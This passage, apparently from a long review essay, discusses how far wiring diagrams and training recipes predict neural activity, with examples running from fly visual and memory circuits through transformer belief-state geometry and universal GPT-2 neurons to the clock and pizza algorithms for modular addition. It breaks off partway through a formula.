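Without input, the voltage drifts back to a resting value *V*₀, at a speed set by the time constant *τ*. Light adds an input *e* if the neuron is a light receptor. The sum covers every neuron *j* that connects to this one. The connectome gives *n*, the number of synapses. The sign *s*, which is positive for excitation and negative for inhibition, comes from separate data on the chemicals that neurons release and respond to. The strength of a single synapse, *a*, is unknown, as are *τ* and *V*₀.

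A network with more than a million connections would normally have more than a million unknown connection strengths. Lappalainen and colleagues reduced the unknowns to 734 by assuming that all neurons of a type are alike. Each type has one *τ* and one *V*₀, and each pair of connected types has one *a*. A connection with ten synapses is therefore exactly twice as strong as a connection with five between the same pair of types.

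The team trained the model on film clips to estimate how each part of the picture was moving. A second, smaller network read the estimate from the model neurons' activity at a single instant. The second network could not detect motion from a single instant, so the model neurons had to detect it. The training used no recordings from living flies. The team repeated the training 50 times, which gave 50 sets of parameters, and compared the ten models that did the task best with results from 26 earlier experimental studies.

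The first comparison tested predictions of whether a neuron responds more to light or to darkness. Experimenters had established this preference for 32 cell types, and the median prediction across the models was correct for all 32. The best single model was correct for 30. The models also correctly singled out two families of cells as motion detectors, T4 for bright edges and T5 for dark edges, and correctly predicted no direction preference in the cells that feed them.

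To find out how much the training had contributed, the team kept the wiring and set the 734 parameters at random. These models still predicted light and dark preferences well, but predicted direction preferences badly. Light and dark preferences probably depend mostly on whether connections excite or inhibit. If light excites a cell that inhibits a second cell, the second will tend to prefer darkness, whatever the exact strengths. Direction preferences depend on timing, and a connectome shows where a cell's inputs come from but not how long they take to arrive. In the trained models, a T4 cell receives fast excitation from the centre of its small patch of view and delayed inhibition from one side. An edge that reaches the centre first produces a response before the inhibition arrives, whereas an edge from the other direction triggers the inhibition early enough to cancel the excitation.

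This is impressive evidence that wiring can predict activity, but mostly coarse activity. "Prefers light" and "responds to upward motion" describe a cell type across many states, so they are closer to Hayek's pattern predictions than to a list of voltages. The model does compute a voltage for every neuron at every moment, and some of the comparisons examined how the response changed over time. One cell type in the model, Tm4, responded to brief flashes in the wrong direction. The model also leaves out electrical synapses and the chemicals that change how neurons behave from hour to hour.

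The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* describes another fly simulation, a wiring-based model of taste in which sugar activated neurons that help move the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. When experimenters silenced those neurons in real flies, the flies stopped moving the proboscis. This confirms that the model identified neurons the movement requires, though it could have identified the same neurons with many different sets of voltages.

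### Fly models that detect motion backwards

The 50 visual models had the same wiring and training task, but did not all work the same way. Lappalainen and colleagues grouped them by how one kind of T4 cell, T4c, responded to films. In one group, T4c preferred upward motion, as it does in real flies. In a second it preferred downward motion, and in a third it had no preference.

The first two groups did the task almost equally well, with average errors of 5.297 and 5.316, so performance alone would have given little reason to prefer the correct one. The group without a preference did slightly worse, at 5.357. A network that always answers "no motion" has an error of 5.77.

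The reversal came from two types of cell, Mi4 and Mi9, that inhibit T4 cells from the sides. In real flies, Mi4 prefers light and Mi9 prefers darkness. In the second group these preferences were reversed, so a bright edge triggered inhibition from the opposite side. The network that took the model's output as its input could adapt to either arrangement. This resembles swapping two hidden units in an artificial network, but here the swap changes what identifiable cells do, and an experimenter can test which version is right.

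One measurement is enough to choose among the three groups of models. If researchers record from T4c in a living fly and see that it prefers upward motion, they can discard the models in two of the groups, and the remaining models also predict Mi4 and Mi9 correctly. The design therefore lets researchers use a small amount of state data to learn about cells that nobody has recorded.

### How many neurons to record

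In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) developed a general theory of when a network's wiring and recordings from a few of its neurons are enough to predict the activity of the rest. They used pairs of simulated networks. The "teacher" stands for a real nervous system whose wiring is known. The "student" has the same wiring but different single-neuron properties, such as how strongly each neuron responds to its input. They adjusted these properties until the student's activity matched the teacher's in a few recorded neurons, then checked whether it also matched in the rest.

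In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that a "student" network with the same wiring and task as a "teacher" network often still had different internal activity. Matching the student to recordings from a small number of the teacher's neurons could remove this difference. Without the teacher's wiring, a student that matched the recorded neurons did not match the others.

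The number of recordings needed depends on the *dimensionality* of the activity, not on the number of neurons. If the activity of 1,000 neurons is always a mixture of three fixed patterns, in proportions that change over time, it has three dimensions, because three numbers are enough to describe it at any moment. The activity of 100,000 neurons also has three dimensions if it mixes three patterns, so by this theory the larger network does not need more recordings just because of its size. The theory can also rank neurons by how much recording from each would improve the predictions. The researchers applied it to networks with the wiring of two real circuits, one that controls movement in fly larvae and one that tracks head direction in adult flies.

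This is encouraging for anyone who can record only a small part of a brain, provided its activity has few dimensions. However, the teacher is a simulation and the student uses the same kind of equation, so the test poses what Scheall calls a data problem but not a theory problem. A real fly may contain processes that the equation leaves out, and matching the activity of a few neurons would not necessarily make up for them.

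Lappalainen and colleagues found that predictions are also better when the wiring is sparse. They built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, then tried to reconstruct each network's activity from its wiring and its task. When each neuron connected to 10 percent of its possible partners, the correlation between the real and reconstructed responses was typically 0.85. At 80 percent, it was 0.38. Sparse wiring helps because each missing connection leaves one fewer strength to estimate. When the reconstruction also used rough estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 however dense the wiring was.

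### Comparing real wiring with shuffled wiring

Many researchers make the stronger claim that a circuit's connectome, its real wiring, is what makes it good at its job. They usually support this by showing that a model with the real wiring performs better than one with shuffled wiring. Liu (2026) argues in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* that this comparison is often unfair, because modellers tend to adjust the unknown parameters until the model with the real wiring works and then use the same values for the shuffled one.

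Liu proved that selecting parameters by the first wiring's score biases the comparison in that wiring's favour, unless the two wirings always pass or fail together. Similarly, if you throw two fair dice many times and keep only the throws in which the first shows 5 or 6, the first die averages 5.5 and the second 3.5. As a check, Liu labelled one shuffled wiring "real" and compared it with others shuffled in the same way. The wiring labelled "real" did better on average, by about 0.02 in one circuit and by as much as 0.18 in another.

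Liu then repeated the comparison in three ways: with parameters tuned for the real wiring, tuned separately for each wiring, and tuned separately but restricted to values that fit independent measurements. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the table gives the advantage of the real wiring.

| Feature of the real wiring | Tuned for real wiring | Tuned separately | Tuned separately within measured limits |
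|---|---|---|---|
| Separate dopamine pathways for reward and punishment | +0.22 | +0.40 | +0.22 |
| Layout of the head-direction circuit | +0.72 | about +0.6 | No measurements available |
| Outputs of the smell-coding cells | +0.09 | +0.09 | −0.09 |

Liu's results support the first two claims. With the real wiring, the peak of activity on the head-direction ring lasted in the dark at 42 percent of the 400 parameter settings Liu tried, and at none after thorough rewiring. When Liu shuffled only one part of the circuit, fair tuning reduced the real wiring's advantage considerably, in one case from 0.42 to 0.13. Liu varied only a few parameters for the whole circuit and notes that other researchers got shuffled wiring to hold a heading by tuning each neuron separately, although not on a ring.

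The third claim concerns the *mushroom body*, where flies learn which smells to approach or avoid. Each smell activates a small fraction of about 5,000 Kenyon cells, which connect to 96 output neurons. Dopamine weakens the connections from the active cells, which records whether the smell came with a reward or a punishment. Liu's model learned 60 smells one after another, and its score was the number it still got right at the end.

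Whether the real wiring beat the shuffled one depended almost entirely on the share of active Kenyon cells that belong to the α′β′ subtype, which has not been measured. The real wiring did better when this share was below about 15 percent and worse when it was above about 22 percent. The subtype makes up 17.7 percent of all Kenyon cells and is reportedly the most excitable, so its share of the active cells should be higher than 17.7 percent. But the model with the real wiring learned poorly at high shares, so a modeller who adjusted the parameters until it learned would usually settle on a low share and conclude that the real wiring was better. Tuning each wiring separately, the usual remedy in machine learning, didn't help because the real wiring performed best at unrealistically low shares.

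Brain imaging gives a better estimate of the α′β′ share. A typical smell activates about 10 percent of the 1,771 αβ cells (roughly 177), 30 percent of the 917 α′β′ cells (275) and 7 percent of the 2,489 γ cells (174), so α′β′ cells make up 44 percent of the 626 active cells. Liu ran the model again with shares between 34 and 50 percent. It learned to the required standard in only one of 120 parameter settings with the real wiring, compared with 34 and 28 percent of them with the two kinds of shuffled wiring.

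A fault in the model is a likelier explanation for this result than flies learning better with scrambled wiring, since real flies have the real wiring and do learn. Liu suggests that the model may lack a form of inhibition that acts differently on each subtype, or that the learning task may not match the conditions of the imaging study. The −0.09 is therefore good evidence against the original argument for the wiring, but very weak evidence about the wiring itself. It also rests on few cases, although Liu wrote down four predictions before running the model on new parameter settings, and all four held.

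Liu's test of the fly visual model shows that an unfair comparison can make a potentially good network look worse than a scrambled one. Liu rotated every connection pattern by 180 degrees. The rotated network is in principle almost as good as the original, because with the same parameters it computes the same thing for a rotated picture, and a suitable readout could turn the answer back. A known solution gives it an error typically within 0.07 of the original's. But with the original parameters and readout, the rotated network did worse in all 50 models than a network whose connection patterns Liu had scrambled. Retraining for 20,000 steps narrowed the gap, but the rotated network still did worse. This criticism doesn't apply directly to the main results of Lappalainen and colleagues, who trained their alternative models separately and judged them mainly against recordings from flies.

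### Which details the wiring fixes

Lappalainen and colleagues also trained models with parts of the wiring information missing, which shows fairly precisely what each part contributes. Predicting whether a cell prefers light or darkness required the signs of the connections. Predicting whether it responds to direction required knowing which individual cells connect, but not how many synapses they share. Predicting which direction it prefers required both. A map of which cell types connect, without the individual cells, gave poor predictions. Treating all excitatory cells as one type and all inhibitory cells as another made predictions as bad as those from random parameters, but merging the four kinds of T4 cell did not make them worse.

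The wiring does not specify how fast neurons respond, how excitable they are or how strong a single synapse is. These properties can determine which direction a T4c cell is tuned to, which subtype of Kenyon cell is active and how long a pyloric cycle lasts. In the simulations of Prinz and colleagues, for example, the cycle length depended largely on the pacemaker cell's own rhythm. Knowing the circuit's task provides some of this missing information, and recordings from well-chosen neurons may provide much of the rest.

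None of these studies had both the complete wiring and the activity of the same animal. The visual model combines partial maps of the fly's brain and repeats them across the eye, and the recordings came from other flies. The model can therefore correctly predict that T4c cells prefer upward motion and still be wrong about the voltage of a particular T4c cell in a particular fly. If flies vary as much as the crustaceans seem to, one set of 734 numbers will not fit them all, and predicting one fly's activity well would require measurements from that fly.

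## What the training recipe fixes inside a neural network, and what varies between runs

Some of the fly models had the correct wiring and did the task well, yet detected motion backwards. Engineers who train an artificial network control more than its wiring and task. They choose its layout, training data, objective (the score that training improves) and learning rule, which together make up the *training recipe*. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that people can understand this recipe but perhaps not the network it produces.

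The code for an image-recognition network takes fewer than 100 lines, and students learn to understand it. Training then produces millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording say nobody can explain how the network tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to those weights. They think people can understand the code but not the trained network because the code is short, and people have so far only understood things they can describe compactly.

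Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules can't lose. Nobody knows a similarly short set of rules for Go. Lillicrap and Kording put the number of reasonably probable Go games at 10^1600 (800 moves with 100 options each), so a rule that excludes half of them still leaves about 10^1599.7. People have long tried to reduce the game to instruction books, largely without success, because any short list of rules leaves out many others that would still improve play.

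The number of games is weak evidence on its own. In Nim, where players take turns removing objects from heaps, a short rule in binary arithmetic gives perfect play however large the heaps are. Some Go programs learn only by playing against themselves, so the rules of Go, the training code and the random seed are enough to reproduce every weight. This is a short and exact description of the network, but using it means repeating the training. Go lacks a shortcut, which is closer to Wolfram's complaint than to a lack of compression.

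The argument is stronger for networks that learn from the world. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. No general principle implies these facts, so a system that knows them has to store them. People recognise roughly 30,000 categories of object and know a lot about each. Lillicrap and Kording therefore expect systems with broad abilities to be harder to compress than ones that only play Go. They are more hopeful about compressing systems that deal with a simple part of the world, such as the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head moves.

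Some neuroscientists hope for a description in between, like the averages physicists use for a gas. Lillicrap and Kording reject the comparison because the atoms in a gas are interchangeable and have short memories, whereas each neuron may be unique and may still carry the effects of events in infancy. They also argue that a short model can't perform a task if the environment it depends on has no short description.

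They conclude that neuroscientists should study anatomy, development and learning, and ask how the brain "learns to work". The amount of inborn information, at least, is limited, because human DNA holds at most 6 billion bits, or about 750 megabytes, and much of that is redundant.

Some of Lillicrap and Kording's evidence is now out of date. In 2019 they wrote that nobody familiar with the available methods would say they gave a good understanding of GPT-2. Researchers have since found the name-completion circuit in GPT-2, and Huang and colleagues have extracted programs from small transformers that are a modest version of the intermediate language Lillicrap and Kording said nobody could offer. Both results cover narrow tasks, and nobody has described all of GPT-2 this way. Lillicrap and Kording also reported that engineers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet below about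 100,000 parameters, but this was a limit of the methods of the time and not a proven minimum.

Their positive claim, that knowing the recipe helps people make useful predictions, is easier to test. If it is right, someone who knows the recipe should be able to predict something about the activations before looking at them.

### Neural collapse

Engineers often continue training an image classifier after it classifies every training image correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, reported that the activations in the last hidden layer then develop a regular structure. The activations for all images of one class converge on almost the same values, the class mean. The class means move as far apart as possible, at equal distances from their common centre and equal angles to each other, and the output weights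 line up with them.

The angle follows from the number of classes, *C*. If you measure the class means from their centre and scale them to length 1, they add up to zero. The squared length of their sum is *C* + *C*(*C* − 1) cos *θ*, where *θ* is the angle between any two, so

cos *θ* = −1 / (*C* − 1)

Three classes form a triangle with angles of 120 degrees at its centre, four form a tetrahedron with angles of about 109 degrees, and for ten classes the angle is about 96 degrees. The formula doesn't determine the figure's orientation in activation space, because rotating it leaves the angles unchanged.

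Theorists did not predict the collapse. They could reasonably have expected no such order, because these networks have far more weights than they need, and noise in the training images might have pushed each network towards a different arrangement. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) describes the collapse as an observation that later theoretical models began to explain, and notes that it sets in gradually, starting before the network reaches perfect accuracy. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), it also depends on the number of parameters, the objective and the course of training.

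Once researchers know the class means of a collapsed network, they can predict its last-layer activations for any training image from the label alone. However, *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that a standard image network collapsed on its training images but not on new ones, and that in several settings more collapse in training went with worse performance on new data. Researchers also can't learn from the pattern how the earlier layers separate cats from dogs.

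### A fractal predicted in advance

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) made a more detailed prediction, and made it in advance. They trained transformers on sequences from a *hidden Markov model*, a machine that moves at random between unobserved states and emits a symbol at each step. Their main example has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C.

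To predict the next letter as well as possible, an observer who knows how the machine works should keep track of the probability of each hidden state. This set of probabilities is called a *belief state*. After each letter *x*, the observer updates the belief *η* to

*η*′ = *ηT*⁽ˣ⁾ / (*ηT*⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where *T*⁽ˣ⁾ lists the probability of each move between states together with the letter *x*, and the bottom line makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

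Suppose the machine stays in the same state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. It then emits the new state's letter with probability 0.6 and each of the other letters with probability 0.2. An observer who starts with one third on each state and sees an A should put 60 percent on A's state and 20 percent on each of the others. Allowing for a possible move changes this to 48, 26 and 26 percent. If the next letter is B, the observer multiplies the probability of B's state by 0.6 and the other two by 0.2, then rescales them. This gives about 32 percent for A's state, 51 percent for B's and 17 percent for the third.

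Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle. For this kind of machine, the points for all possible sequences form a *fractal*, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues predicted that a transformer trained only to guess the next letter would contain the same pattern in its activations.

To check, they ran every possible input through the trained network and recorded the 64 numbers in its final layer. They then used linear regression to find the plane in this 64-dimensional space that best matched the calculated beliefs. The points in that plane reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02.

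A regression on 64 numbers might find a convincing pattern in almost any data, so the controls matter. The pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually. When the team fitted the regression on 20 percent of the inputs, it worked about as well on the other 80 percent. When they shuffled which beliefs were paired with which inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle.

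Another experiment tested whether the network stores more than its prediction of the next bit. The machine emitted two random bits and then a third that was 1 if they differed and 0 if they matched. It has 36 belief states, many of which imply the same next bit but different later ones. Distances between the network's activations matched distances between belief states closely (*R*² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but matched distances between next-bit predictions poorly (0.31). This pattern appeared only when all the layers were taken together.

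The theory specifies what information a good predictor needs, but it does not require the network to store that information in this linear form. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves the two-bit task perfectly without storing it that way. They also did not test whether their networks use the pattern to update their predictions. Their machines had only three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. For ordinary language, a full record of beliefs would need more dimensions than the network has, so the network would have to compress any such record.

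### Adding the layout to the theory

The update rule processes a sequence one letter at a time, but an attention head processes all the earlier letters in parallel. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out how this limitation changes the pattern. In one-layer transformers, they found a different fractal after the attention step, which the MLP then turned into the expected one.

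They could derive this intermediate figure by assuming that attention starts with one third on each state and adds a separate correction for each letter, ignoring how the letters combine. In the example above, this puts the third state at 13 percent after A and B, while the exact answer is 17 percent. The theory also implies that the attention to a letter should shrink by a constant factor of 1 − 3*x* for every step back, where *x* is the chance of moving to each of the other states. For *x* = 0.15 the factor is 0.55, and a network they trained with this setting followed the predicted curve closely.

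Piotrowski and colleagues saw the intermediate fractal before they derived it, so the theory's match with it is partly an explanation after the fact. But the theory also implies that the corrections should alternate in sign when *x* is above one third, because the factor is then negative. Attention weights can't be negative, so one head should not be enough. Networks with one head represented the beliefs incompletely and predicted less well, whereas networks with two heads learned the arrangement that the theory implies. The fit was best when each state emitted its own letter with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and it gradually weakened outside that range.

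In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) predicted how many dimensions a network would use. They ran five independent processes side by side and gave each of the 432 combinations of outputs its own token, so nothing in the data showed that there were five processes. Tracking the belief about each process separately takes two numbers per process, or ten altogether, whereas tracking every combination of their states would take 3^5 − 1 = 242.

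About 11 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the trained transformers' activations. A record of every combination would have needed 135 by the same measure. Even networks with 480 dimensions, which had plenty of room for that record, used the smaller representation. As predicted, each process had its own set of directions, roughly at right angles to the others.

The team then replaced some tokens with random ones, which made the beliefs about the five processes depend on each other, so keeping a separate record for each process lost information. The networks still began with about ten dimensions. When there was a lot of noise, they used more dimensions later in training and recovered the lost accuracy. The training recipe therefore seems to favour separate records even when they are not the best arrangement for the task, which could not have been predicted from the task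 alone.

### From invented symbols to text

These theories are harder to test on ordinary text, because nobody knows its hidden states. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a known one. While Google's language model Gemma generated text, Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight unrelated feature directions. At each token, the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 or changed to one of its two neighbours on an imaginary ring. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on the resulting 400,000 documents.

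The new network did track the hidden state. A regression from its activations accounted for 49 percent of the variation in the beliefs of an ideal observer who knew exactly how the text was produced. It also identified the true state 57.7 percent of the time, compared with 76.2 percent for the ideal observer. But most of this did not depend on the ring, since a control network trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven reached 41 percent on the first measure.

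The ring was easier to see in the arrangement of the states themselves. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each state, using only the text before the first change of direction, so that traces of a neighbouring state could not create a false ring. Of the 2,520 ways to order eight states around a ring, the true order fitted these averages best, whereas in the control networks it ranked near the middle. But the ring accounted for only 38 percent of the differences between the averages, and it was not visible in the two directions along which they differed most.

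In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for belief states in a larger Gemma model without planting anything. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Levinson looked for groups of features whose combined activity filled a triangle or tetrahedron, and found 13 candidates. In five of them, the position inside the figure predicted the model's next token better than any single feature did, at least for some inputs. Only one of these five also responded as expected when Levinson pushed the activations towards a different corner. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. This is also a much weaker test than looking for a particular fractal, because the theory did not specify which hidden variables to look for.

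For some words, the statistics of ordinary language do lead to a definite prediction. Researchers had already found that language models arrange the months in a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explained the circle by how often words appear near each other. They found that the tendency of two months to appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. If you shift every month forward by one, the table of these tendencies stays the same. In simple models that learn only from such a table, it follows that month *m* has the coordinates

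cos(2π*m*/12), sin(2π*m*/12)

multiplied by a constant, plus smaller terms that complete two or more cycles a year. The two main coordinates put the months on a circle. A similar calculation gives a rippled curve for historical years. Both shapes matched those in simple word models and in large language models.

The circle still appeared in the simple models even when the team removed every sentence that mentioned two months. Many other words, such as "snow", also vary with the season, so they carry the same information.

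This qualifies Lillicrap and Kording's point about balloons. Some of what a network learns about the world follows from a short statement about the data, though nobody wrote that statement into the code. But the facts about clowns and foil don't follow from a symmetry that fixes the positions of the twelve months, and nobody has measured how much of a language model's knowledge is of each kind.

### Neurons that recur across GPT-2 runs

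If the recipe determined every detail, two runs that differ only in their random seed would produce the same network. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five runs of GPT-2 with the same architecture and data in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. Reordering the hidden neurons doesn't change a network's output, so they matched neurons by activity rather than position. They recorded activations over 100 million tokens and, for each neuron in one network, looked for the most similarly active neuron in each of the others.

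A high correlation can arise by chance when there are so many neurons to choose from. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search on random mixtures of neurons and used the average result as a baseline. They called a neuron *universal* if its average correlation exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3 percent, compared with 4.2 percent in the small version.

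The cut-off of 0.5 is arbitrary, as they acknowledge, and a lower one would give a larger share. The result shows that the recipe rarely fixes what a single neuron does. The networks could still differ in less than 98 percent of what they learned, because two networks could hold the same information but spread it differently over their neurons.

The recurring neurons were usually easy to interpret. One became active when the previous token contained a comma, another in medical texts, and others on words that start with a particular letter. A neuron's closest match in the other network also tended to be at a similar depth. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five runs through training and found that such neurons appeared early and that more than 80 percent of them were still universal at later stages. Removing them made the predictions significantly worse, so the networks do use them.

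### Features that depend on the measuring tool

We might expect features to recur more often than neurons, because a feature can involve many neurons. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested how reliably sparse autoencoders find features. They kept the language model and the data fixed and changed only the autoencoder's seed, so any difference in the features found comes from the autoencoder, not the language model.

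Researchers paired the features of two autoencoders one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine of the angle between their directions was at least 0.7, which allows angles up to about 45 degrees. For Pythia, a small language model, 42 percent of the features were shared. For the larger Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, 30 percent were. Even with nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in each were missing from all the others. Many of these had clear explanations, so a feature can be easy to interpret and still not appear in another run.

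Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement when they trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. About 52 percent of the features reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about 10 percent reappeared in 5 percent of them or fewer. These figures are not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the two studies used different models, dictionary sizes and ways of counting a match. Paulo and Belrose also found that smaller dictionaries agree more.

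The unstable features were active less often than the stable ones and tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them made little difference to the language model's predictions, even when the team removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

The individual features changed from run to run, but the unstable ones together covered much the same part of activation space each time. Gerasimov and colleagues showed that this can happen using artificial data built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. They also recovered the plane, but represented it with different directions each time, so a feature in the plane had only about a 25 percent chance of reappearing in another run.

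In GPT-2 the shared region was much larger than a plane. The unstable features had an effective dimension of about 60 percent of the activation space, compared with about 80 percent for the stable ones. Knowing that a feature lies in such a large region narrows down its direction only a little. The artificial example doesn't prove that every unstable feature in GPT-2 has this cause.

When the team trained autoencoders on the activations of an untrained GPT-2, few of the features were stable, so the agreement is not simply an artifact of the autoencoders. Automatic explanations of these features could still score well.

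### Networks with the same dynamics and different geometry

Networks may be more alike in how their states change than in where those states lie. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 recurrent networks, which follow the state equation directly, on each of several tasks (*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*).

In one task, three inputs occasionally sent a pulse of +1 or −1, and the network had to keep outputting the latest pulse from each, which meant storing one of 2^3 = 8 combinations. The networks did this with eight stable *fixed points*, arranged roughly at the corners of a cube. A network at a stable fixed point stays there until a pulse arrives, and returns to it after a small disturbance. Unstable fixed points between the corners directed the activity from one corner to another.

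The team compared the networks' geometry by stretching and rotating the activity of two networks to see how well it lined up. Networks with different layouts or unit functions differed considerably by this measure. The team compared the networks' dynamics by drawing a diagram of each network's fixed points and the chances of moving from each point to the others. These diagrams were very similar across all the layouts.

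This experiment trained 2,880 networks, using 30 seeds for each of 96 combinations of layout, unit function, size and training penalty. The geometry differed mainly between layouts and unit functions. The experiment therefore shows that the task determines the dynamics more firmly than the geometry, but it doesn't show that changing the seed alone alters the geometry. The team also left out the networks with an unusual number of fixed points, which were fewer than 10 percent of the total but the most likely to have worked differently.

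A diagram of eight resting states and the routes between them is the kind of summary that Lillicrap and Kording doubted would work for brains. It leaves out individual units, much as temperature leaves out individual atoms, and it works even if the units aren't interchangeable. But remembering three pulses is a very simple task, and they had already allowed that simple domains could have good models.

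### The level of detail that the recipe predicts

In these cases, the recipe is a better guide to the relations between states than to the states themselves. It can determine the angle between two classes, the number of dimensions that a set of beliefs occupies, the order of the months or the routes between memories, but not which neuron takes part, how the figure is oriented or which of several equivalent sets of features an autoencoder will find. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in circuits, whose algorithms stay fairly consistent across training and model size while the components that carry them out change. However, networks trained on modular addition can differ even in the algorithm they use.

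The missing details are often easy to measure once someone knows what to look for. In the experiment with the three-state machine, the theory predicted the fractal, and a regression on a fifth of the inputs located the plane containing it in the network's activations. The beliefs calculated from the update rule then predicted where the activations for the remaining inputs would fall within that plane. Researchers needed the theory to know which plane to look for, and they needed the measurements to determine any of the 64 numbers.

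In the successful cases, however, the researchers had more than the training code and data. They could also describe the structure of the data in a few lines, either because they had created it or because, as with the months, it has a simple symmetry. Nobody has such a description of everything in a language model's training text. So for most of what these models learn, researchers can't yet work out from the recipe what they will find inside the model, even though the full recipe is available.

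## Recovering the algorithm a trained network has learned

Researchers usually have to examine a network's weights and activations after training to find out which algorithm it has learned. They have done this most completely for a small transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. For example, 100 + 30 = 130, so the answer is 17. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it learned to answer nearly all the others correctly.

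### Addition as rotation

You can add hours on a clock face by adding angles, and the network uses the same method on a circle with 113 positions. It converts each number *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), the coordinates of a point on a circle, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. The whole number *k*, the *frequency*, determines how far round the circle the point moves when *a* increases by 1. Adding 113 to *a* returns the point to the same place, so the network doesn't need to divide.

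With *k* = 14, the number 100 becomes −0.77 and 0.64, and 30 becomes −0.21 and −0.98. The network combines the two points with standard identities from trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

The results are 0.79 and 0.62, the coordinates of the number 17. These identities require multiplication, which attention helps with. An attention head multiplies the information it copies by an attention weight. In this network both vary as waves, so the head's output contains products such as cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*).

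Finally, the network scores every possible answer *c* from 0 to 112:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is 17. But at frequency 14 the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998, so the network adds up the scores from five frequencies:

| Answer *c* | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
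|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

(The trained network gives the five frequencies somewhat different weights, which the table ignores.)

Nanda and colleagues had good evidence for this account. Waves of this form explained 95 percent of the variation in the network's scores. Of the 512 neurons in the MLP, 433 closely followed a formula built from waves of a single frequency. Replacing those neurons' activations with values from the formula left accuracy unchanged and raised the error measure used in training by only 3 percent. Keeping only the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines halved the error, and removing them made the network do worse than guessing.

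Someone who understands this algorithm perfectly still can't predict which frequencies a newly trained network will use. Four other runs, which differed only in the random seed, used the frequencies 2, 9, 19 and 31; 40, 44 and 53; 31, 45, 49 and 52; and 17, 32, 42 and 51. Because 113 is prime, every frequency gives each number its own place on the circle, so a network can use any of the 56 distinct frequencies. There are about 3.8 million ways to choose five of them. But once researchers have read a neuron's frequency from the trained network and fitted a few coefficients, they can usually predict that neuron's activation fairly well for all 12,769 input pairs.

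The network memorised its training pairs within about 1,400 passes through the data but still failed on new pairs for thousands of passes after that. Knowing the algorithm also let Nanda and colleagues see it forming during this period, although the change was not visible in the network's answers. They did this by measuring how well the network would do with only the five key frequencies. They could not predict when the network would start to answer new pairs correctly.

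### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found that some used a different algorithm. They call this new algorithm the *pizza* and Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the *clock*.

A pizza network also puts the numbers on a circle, but it takes the point halfway between the two inputs. On a clock face, 1 + 1, 12 + 2 and 11 + 3 all make 2 o'clock, and the halfway points of these pairs all lie on the line from 1 to 7. Each answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the halfway point is on. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from units that replace negative totals with zero, so it doesn't need attention to multiply anything.

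This method fails when the inputs are opposite each other. The point halfway between 10 and 4 is the centre of the clock, and so is the point halfway between 9 and 3, although the first pair makes 2 o'clock and the second makes 12. The scores show the same weakness:

clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

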